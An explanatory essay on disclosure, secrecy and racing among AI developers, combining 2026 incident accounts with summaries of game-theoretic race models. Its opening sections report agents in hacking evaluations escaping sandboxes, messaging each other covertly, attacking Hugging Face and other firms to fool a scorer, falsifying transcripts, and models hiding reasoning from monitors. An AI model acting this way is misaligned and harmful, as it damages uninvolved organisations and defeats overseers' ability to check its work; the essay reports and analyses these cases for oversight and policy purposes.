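In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to cut the agent off from the internet and other agents.

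ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face.

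Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the data they needed, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never set up the check the agents expected, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

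About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Keeping the main model internal did not protect Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the same server. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the server down. Staff found that agents had taken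 administrator control of it. Staff then blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw.

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous agents, but Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after an alarm on its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described the May activity in early August at the Black Hat security conference, about ten weeks after its staff first noticed it.

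Earlier disclosure might have helped Hugging Face. In May, agents had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials to search its site and create a repository there, so a warning would have given the company reason to cancel exposed credentials and watch for more agents. But it could not have led anyone to fix the flaw that let agents out in July, because nobody knew of it yet. Secrecy towards outsiders was only part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it.

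Clem Delangue of Hugging Face concluded more broadly that "AI safety won’t be solved by any single company working in secret". His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, outside investigators improved the public account of the attack. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, work in its offices for an initial two days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and reported that these were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about a thousand more, and METR substantially revised its findings.

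The investigation's limits restrict what readers can conclude from it. It did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR said that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

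The evidence would have been hard to interpret even with unrestricted access. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, though the cases METR found were small tests. METR has argued that a full inquiry should trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The team had six days. An embedded evaluator with lasting access to OpenAI's systems and staff could have asked about the messages in May.

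### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest of the six dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

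Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment run by Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3, had left them connected. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. However, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company, while an internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

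Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On American public radio, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests that Irregular ran. Google learned of this in July but said nothing publicly until September, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it, as Willison (2026) noted. Google said disclosure was not warranted because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company.

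| Company | When models broke in | When the company knew | When it told the public | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alarm |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | A report in The Information |
| Google | May | July | 18 September | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |

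OpenAI also reported a break-in during a test at Irregular, so the same contractor's mistakes affected four developers. If the first company to notice had warned the others, they could have checked their own tests sooner. But outside testing also creates risks. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for a test in July, and the agents took unsanctioned actions online in 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick people into accepting malicious code. Each additional group that tests a dangerous model can make such mistakes, though AISI published its account within about a week.

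Outsiders sometimes discover incidents because agents leave traces on websites that other people control. In September 2026 independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. The researchers then found that in May agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had edited pages and tried to exploit a note-taking tool. An agent that alters only its developer's own code or experiments leaves no such traces, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to the total number.

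Companies still have considerable freedom over what they disclose. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties to be in place before a more serious incident occurs. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent audits, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

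### What employees told Axios

If a failure leaves no outside trace and the company says nothing, the public may hear of it only from employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that people's control over AI was falling dangerously behind its power. Some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that in some tests, people had found the systems difficult or even impossible to control.

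Some of the sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The sources also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. These replies address the general concern, but outsiders can't learn from them how often the models deceived their monitors or what the companies did about it.

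The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to reflect one employee's grudge and is good evidence of serious concern inside the two companies. It cannot show how widespread that concern is, because the companies employ thousands of people and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. There may also be fewer separate observations than sources, since several sources may have described the same test or repeated what colleagues told them. Without the transcripts, readers cannot tell whether a model hid its reasoning once in an artificial test or regularly in everyday work.

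METR's investigation supports only part of what the sources said. It confirmed that agents had falsified records of their actions to see whether they could fool a scorer. But the agents it studied discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning and showed little interest in altering that reasoning. The claim that newer models conceal their reasoning rests on the anonymous accounts. This claim is the more worrying one because developers and investigators rely on that reasoning to understand what an agent was trying to do.

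Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs or face legal action for speaking openly. Transformer reported that supporters of transparency want companies to guarantee protection for whistleblowers. With that protection, more employees could give their names and provide evidence that others can check.

### Safety research that companies do not publish

Companies also hold back safety research unrelated to any incident. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gathers accounts from current and former staff at the big laboratories. It expresses confidence that the laboratories keep some safety work internal, but much less confidence about why.

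Many of the possible reasons for not publishing safety work are benign. Writing a good paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next problem. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that are not novel enough for a journal or conference. A company may also want to confirm an alarming early result before announcing it, because false alarms would make people less likely to believe a true one.

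A company may also withhold findings for strategic reasons, which the post calls "safety hoarding". It may want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or hope to be the first to comply if regulations tighten. If it has found a technique that makes models safer but costs too much to use, publishing the technique would invite criticism for not using it. It may also worry that describing a problem it cannot solve will make it look bad.

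Staff accounts differ on how freely AI companies publish their research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its work relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said that he had met resistance when his research drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers there said that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Staff at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, though teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

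If researchers leave results unpublished only because they lack time, flattering and unflattering results should go missing about equally often, but a company protecting its reputation would probably withhold more of the unflattering ones. The accounts from DeepMind and from Adler suggest that companies sometimes do this. Outsiders cannot measure how often, because they would need a list of the unpublished work.

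The self-driving car industry provides firmer evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry in 2025 about why companies rarely share crash data, and found that companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. They have to show that their vehicles are safe before deploying them, so this knowledge helps them reach the market first. AI companies mostly face no such requirement. If governments introduce one without also requiring companies to share safety findings, they could give AI companies more reason to hoard those findings.

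Companies that withhold safety research can argue that publishing it may help rivals build stronger models or help attackers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models follow human wishes. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought in money for building more capable models. Research into the inner workings of models might reveal ways to make them more efficient. A detailed account of how testers got past a released model's safeguards could show attackers how to do the same. Models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour might also learn to misbehave, although developers could filter such papers out of the training data.

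This reply is most convincing for working attacks on systems already in use. Even then, a company can give a private warning before publishing, as security researchers do. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told the maker of the software server about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The reply is less convincing for techniques that would mainly help rivals. Withholding them slows other companies, but the company that discovered them can still use them to build stronger models. If it were mainly worried about the pace of AI progress, it would have reason to avoid using them too.

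Reports of failures usually help attackers and rivals much less. Anthropic explained what its models had done in all three incidents but withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations the models had attacked. This gave other developers enough information to check their own tests without revealing to attackers which organisations had weak defences.

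## How rivals' knowledge of one another changes the incentive to cut corners

When developers publish their training methods, they help rivals build better models, which narrows the capability gap, the distance in ability between the leading developer and the next. If they publish only their test scores, the gap stays the same, but each learns how far ahead or behind it is. Either disclosure can change how much safety work a developer thinks it can do and still compete.

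OpenAI's release of its perplexity record in November revealed almost nothing beyond the model's capability, since nobody can rebuild a model from a graph of its scores. A technical paper usually reveals both a method and how well it works.

### What a leader loses when rivals catch up

Bostrom argued that open science and open code would leave competitors closer together in the last stage of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems near the state of the art.

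In his example, a developer has a fully working system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. It may not have been able to do this work earlier, because the controls depend on details of the finished system. The developer can stop to do the work if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if the rival is only two months behind, stopping probably means losing the lead to a less careful team. With more teams close behind, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate controls, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

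In a close race, the leading developer might also lose its lead by choosing a safer system that performs worse, even temporarily. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version for a while as it looked for controls that reduce performance less.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. If so, a closed developer that stopped work for six months could lose its whole lead over them. But it might keep some of that lead, because its internal models may be months ahead of its public ones and because rivals that learn from its papers or train on its models' answers would slow down too.

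The downside of sharing a method also depends on when a developer shares it. Bostrom pointed out that if the dangerous stage is far off, methods published now would have spread by then even without publication. A developer could therefore publish early and stop later. But if others expect it to stop, its early openness does little to convince them that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI.

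Sharing methods can also bring in more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI, if built, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

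### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to isolate the effect of revealing capabilities. The model holds methods fixed and changes only what each team knows.

Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the best performance builds the first powerful AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

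A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team can make up almost any deficit by dropping its precautions. At μ = 3, a weak team often has no chance of catching a strong one, whatever risks it takes. The calculations below assume two teams with an enmity of 0.9.

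When capabilities are public, both teams can see that the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The rival would then win and succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader's best choice is min(1, *d*/*e*), the highest level of safety that gives its rival no reason to overtake.

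With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution. Its safety falls to 0.67 with a gap of 0.6 and to 0.33 with a gap of 0.3. This is a simple version of Bostrom's argument. If the leader shares a method that halves its lead, it can maintain only half as much safety.

The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *d*/*e* over all possible gaps. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and a gap *d* has probability density 2(μ − *d*)/μ². When μ is at least *e*, the average is *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²), which is 27% at μ = 3 and 63% at μ = 1.

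**Private capabilities.** Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and so must base its safety on *x* alone. Suppose also that both teams follow a rule *s* = *ax*, where *a* is still to be found. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it can beat a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *a*) above its own. The chance that the rival falls in that band is ε/((1 − *a*)μ), and each such win is worth *es*, because the team's own success replaces its rival's. But the disaster risk also rises by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability *x*/μ.

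In equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, so the gain equals the loss, or *es*/(1 − *a*) = *x*. Substituting *s* = *ax* gives *a* = 1/(1 + *e*). A team's safety is therefore min(1, *x*/(1 + *e*)). With enmity of 0.9, a team takes every precaution once its capability reaches 1.9.

The more capable team always wins under this rule, and the density of the winner's capability *x* is 2*x*/μ². Averaging 1 − *s* over this density gives a risk of (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1 + *e*, and 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) when μ is smaller. The risk is 13% at μ = 3 and 65% at μ = 1.

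In the no-information case, if the teams do not know even their own capabilities, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is again worth *es*. It also reduces the team's payoff by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/2, which gives *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. The risk is zero at μ = 3 and 44% at μ = 1.

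| μ | Risk with public capabilities | Risk with private capabilities | Risk with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 65% | 44% |
| 1.44 | 49% | 49% | 20% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 0% |

### Why the safer case changes

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. For example, if μ = 3 and two teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4, the leader's safety is only 0.11 when it knows its rival's capability. When it knows only its own, it takes every precaution, because it knows that it is strong and probably ahead.

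When capabilities are private, a winner cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.9, and a team that weak wins only if its rival is weaker still. As μ grows, the chance that two teams are close falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ, but the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ². Public capabilities therefore compare less and less favorably with private ones further down the table.

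At μ = 1, no team's capability can reach 1.9, so when capabilities are private, even a team that is far ahead cuts corners. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.47 when it cannot see its rival's capability and 0.89 when it can. Seeing the rival's capability still reduces safety when the teams are close. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, the leader's safety falls from 0.47 to 0.06. Across all possible pairs, these effects almost cancel, and public capabilities are safer by two percentage points.

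The case with no information is the safest at every μ in the table, but secrecy between rivals cannot produce it, because a developer that hides its results from others still knows them itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Frontier developers now track their own progress closely, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public.

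The choice between public and private capabilities also depends on enmity. At *e* = 0.5, the risks at μ = 3 fall to 16% with public capabilities and 8% with private ones. At μ = 1, the risks fall to 42% and 56%, so the advantage of public capabilities grows from two points to 14. At *e* = 1, public capabilities are never safer. In the model, developers therefore have more reason to reveal their capabilities when they would not much mind a rival succeeding.

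More competitors usually raise the risk of catastrophe. With five teams, μ = 3 and enmity of 0.9, the risk is 51% with public capabilities, 46% with private ones and 33% with no information. But when capabilities are private and μ is large (above about 6.6 in this example), five teams are safer than two, because the most capable of five is less likely to be weak.

### Races that luck can decide

In this model the best performer wins even if its margin is tiny, so a team that is almost level has a strong reason to drop one more precaution. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker performer win sometimes. Their model is about states developing military technology but otherwise has the same structure. If two states' performances differ by *k*, the better performer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where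 e is the mathematical constant and *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety level *s* by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4, and each extra win is worth enmity × *s*. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives a safety level of 2/(enmity × *m*), capped at 1.

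| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two level rivals with enmity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races, so it falls quickly as luck comes to matter more. It falls more slowly when capabilities are private, because a state that cannot see its rival's capabilities has to allow for many possible gaps between them, and at most of those gaps a small change in its own performance made little difference even when luck mattered less. Public knowledge still has the advantage that states far apart in capability can see the gap and compete less.

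For μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public capabilities were safer when *m* was below 6 and private ones were safer when it was above 6. In the original model, where the race is perfectly decisive, public and private capabilities carry almost the same risk at these values, about 49%. At a higher μ, private capabilities would have a clearer advantage in very decisive races.

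Greater decisiveness also makes the race more dangerous overall. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states know only their own capabilities, or no one's, risk always rises with *m* unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they proved only that risk is higher when *m* is very large than when it is close to zero.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when developers are confident about what it takes to succeed, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent far more on the bomb and became more secretive. In 1945 it carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the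 explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The war was also becoming more desperate in those years, so we can't tell how much of the change came from greater certainty and how much from greater enmity.

In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed to experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and warned that hype about rapid progress might make developers take more risks. Developers now have better reasons to expect rapid progress. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern. A company that expects AI to speed up its research may think a small lead will quickly become a large one. If its rivals think so too, they will treat the race as highly decisive, and showing them that they are nearly level becomes more dangerous.

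### What past races suggest

Emery-Xu and colleagues matched their results to several historical races. In one, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was in a close race. The American government had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme little urgency. It then hurried, failed with a launch in December, and put a satellite into orbit the following January.

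South Africa avoided setting off a nuclear arms race by building its six weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had got, and they did not speed up their own programmes. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but they could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were and chose not to race.

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. Countries that stay out of nuclear races also avoid sanctions and get access to civilian nuclear technology. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but there are too few of them to estimate how often publicity calms a race and how often it speeds one up.

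### When losers can cause disasters too

A company can cause serious harm while testing a model, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, even if it never builds the most powerful AI. The basic model doesn't include any harm from a losing team's recklessness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the probability of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The more weight the loser has, the less safety both sides choose. A state's caution still reduces its performance by as much as before, but if it wins, that caution now provides only part of the protection against disaster. When states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety has equal weight, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if the winner's alone mattered, unless it is already at the maximum.

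The loser is also likely to be the less capable state and to have taken fewer precautions. In simulations with public capabilities, spreading the risk between winner and loser again made disaster more likely. A careful leader is therefore less reassuring to the public, because a developer that has fallen behind can do damage before the race ends.

### When it is safer for a laggard to catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), identifies conditions under which a narrower gap reduces danger when teams can see it, contrary to the results described so far. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a version well within a state's knowledge is safer than one at the limit of that knowledge.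 A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk of disaster.

Suppose the laggard has reached the first level of knowledge and the leader has reached the second. If the laggard deploys now, it has to use a technology it barely understands. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each such attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard first catches up to the second level, it can deploy an equally capable technology with a 1% risk.

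Whether catching up lowers the total risk depends on what the laggard would otherwise do. If enmity is high and its current technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys immediately despite the risk, and helping it catch up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak, it waits, and catching up gives it a reason to start deploying. If enmity is very low, both sides wait until they can deploy safely. This pattern does not hold for all parameter values. Stafford and colleagues proved it for cases where deploying well within one's knowledge is nearly safe, deploying at the limit of that knowledge carries an intermediate risk, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough.

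This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about what a laggard gains from knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that gains capability becomes a stronger competitor, and the leader has to respond. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard also learns to do the same thing more safely, and it can choose to wait. The effect of sharing a method therefore depends partly on whether the recipient also gains the understanding needed to use it safely. A downloadable model makes a laggard more capable but may not provide that understanding.

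This result would be hard to act on, because a developer would have to judge both how hostile a rival is and how good its technology is, and a mistake about either could make help harmful. Stafford and colleagues warned against reading their work as advice to narrow or widen gaps between great powers. They suggested that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, might work better.

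They also found that sharing safety techniques, which Bostrom favoured, can make a race more dangerous, because a state that was holding back may decide to use a technology once it becomes slightly safer. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both sides deploy the riskiest version they can whenever an attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard doesn't deploy while it is behind in the safest equilibrium. A technique that cut the risk of each attempt from 18% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger of the race.

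This objection is weaker for the internal models that frontier developers already use heavily, because making them safer would lead to little extra deployment. Sharing a safety technique probably helps in that case. The objection is more serious when a company is withholding a model because it is too dangerous to release, and a partial fix would persuade the company to release it.

### Developers who can respond to one another

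In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once. Real developers choose repeatedly and can change course when a rival does. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). A developer that takes this position needs to know what its rivals are doing.

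*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no risk. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

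If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is moderate, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race, so both outcomes are stable. If the danger is large enough, pacing is still stable, but racing at all times is not.

Hidden internal models make moderate danger harder to manage. Suppose firms see a rival's model only on its release, six months after it was built, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. A firm that secretly starts racing can then gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it cannot undo that lead. Fudenberg and Koh found that under moderate danger, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. Pacing is unstable at any delay when the danger is small, but it can be stable at any delay when the danger is large, because a secret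 lead is not worth the risk.

Secrecy about capabilities can therefore lower risk when teams choose once and raise it when they can respond to one another. Today's developers seem closer to the second situation, since they release models every few months and monitor one another. But near the end of a race, a developer might believe that its next move will settle the outcome. Its rivals could then no longer punish it for speeding up, so its situation would be closer to a one-time choice.

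Learning sooner what rivals are doing doesn't always encourage restraint, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that cannot restart once they stop and don't know whether their rival is a reckless type that will never stop. When such a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. When firms have a moderate level of trust in each other, faster detection can therefore make it impossible for both to stop early. If detection becomes faster still, both can stop early again, because each knows the other will respond almost at once.

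All these results assume that developers work out their best response and follow it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with language models in a repeated AI race that lasted nine rounds on average. In each round, the unsafe choice brought a higher reward than the safe one whatever the other player did, and the danger came only later. People's choices varied more than those of the leading language models, which tended towards extremes. Real companies are therefore unlikely to settle on the exact safety levels in the tables above, although they would still face the incentives behind those levels.

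### Unknown enmity and false claims

In the basic model, every team has the same level of enmity, meaning how badly it wants to stop its rivals from winning, and every team knows that level. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its rival's enmity. With a capability gap of 0.3, the leader can choose safety of 0.6 if the rival's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.33 if it is 0.9. A leader that is unsure of its rival's enmity may prepare for the worse case and give up safety unnecessarily.

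The leading developer could also underestimate its rival's enmity. If it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the rival's enmity is actually 0.9, the rival will overtake it with safety just below 0.3, and the chance of a disaster will be about 70%. Developers can't infer enmity from test scores, so they can know one another's capabilities exactly and still misjudge one another's intentions. Distrust of those intentions can therefore make a race more dangerous even when the capability gap stays the same.

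The model also assumes that public information about capabilities is true. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet government hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up.

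AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, since impressive results attract customers and investors and may discourage rivals. They can also publish only the tests on which they do well. A rival that doubts the claims has to guess, much as if the company had said nothing. One that believes an exaggerated claim may think it is further behind than it is and take risks to catch up.

### Precautions that do not slow a developer down

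In these models, a safer system is always weaker or slower. Some real precautions have this effect. Months of extra testing delay a release, and an AI system that people supervise closely gets less done. But some safety work makes a product better, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did with chatbots. A company in a close race has no reason to drop a technique like that.

The models apply only to safety work that slows development, and they exaggerate the danger if little safety work does. Sharing a technique that improves both safety and performance makes the rivals who adopt it safer but also more capable. The narrower gap between developers may then lead all of them to cut back on the precautions that do slow them down.

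Cutting corners can also slow a developer down. Better containment would have taken OpenAI some work beforehand, but it might have prevented both the three-day halt to its tests in July and the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

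## How secrecy leads to distrust and to new competing groups

The race models take as given the number of competing developers and their enmity, meaning how much each would mind a rival winning. Secrecy may raise both. When a leading developer hides its plans and safeguards, others cannot tell whether it is being careful, so they may assume the worst. If it promises to be careful, they give the promise little weight because they cannot check it. Some people who distrust the leader start or join a competing group. The leader then has another rival to hide its work from, and the new group soon keeps secrets too.

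If this argument is right, secrecy can make a race more dangerous even while it protects the leader's head start. Teams choose less safety when enmity is higher, and usually also when there are more teams. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the extra laboratories do not change the total danger at a given level of research effort. In Gan's model, all the laboratories slow down if every one publishes its capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule.

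Trust matters even more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, which defines it as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational enough to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, according to a summary in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. As trust grows, two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever.

### What makes rivals cooperate

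A company that would prefer to be careful may still cut corners if it expects its rivals to. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe the conditions under which companies can avoid this. They say a company cooperates when it keeps its work on safety, security and social effects at an acceptable level, and defects when it lets that work fall below that level. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete to build the best product.

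Call a company's payoff *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues drew five conditions from this. The first is high trust, which means a high *p*. The other four concern the payoffs: both companies gain a lot from care (shared upside), a careful company loses little if its rival is careless (low exposure), a careless company gains little at a careful rival's expense (low advantage), and both do badly if both are careless (shared downside).

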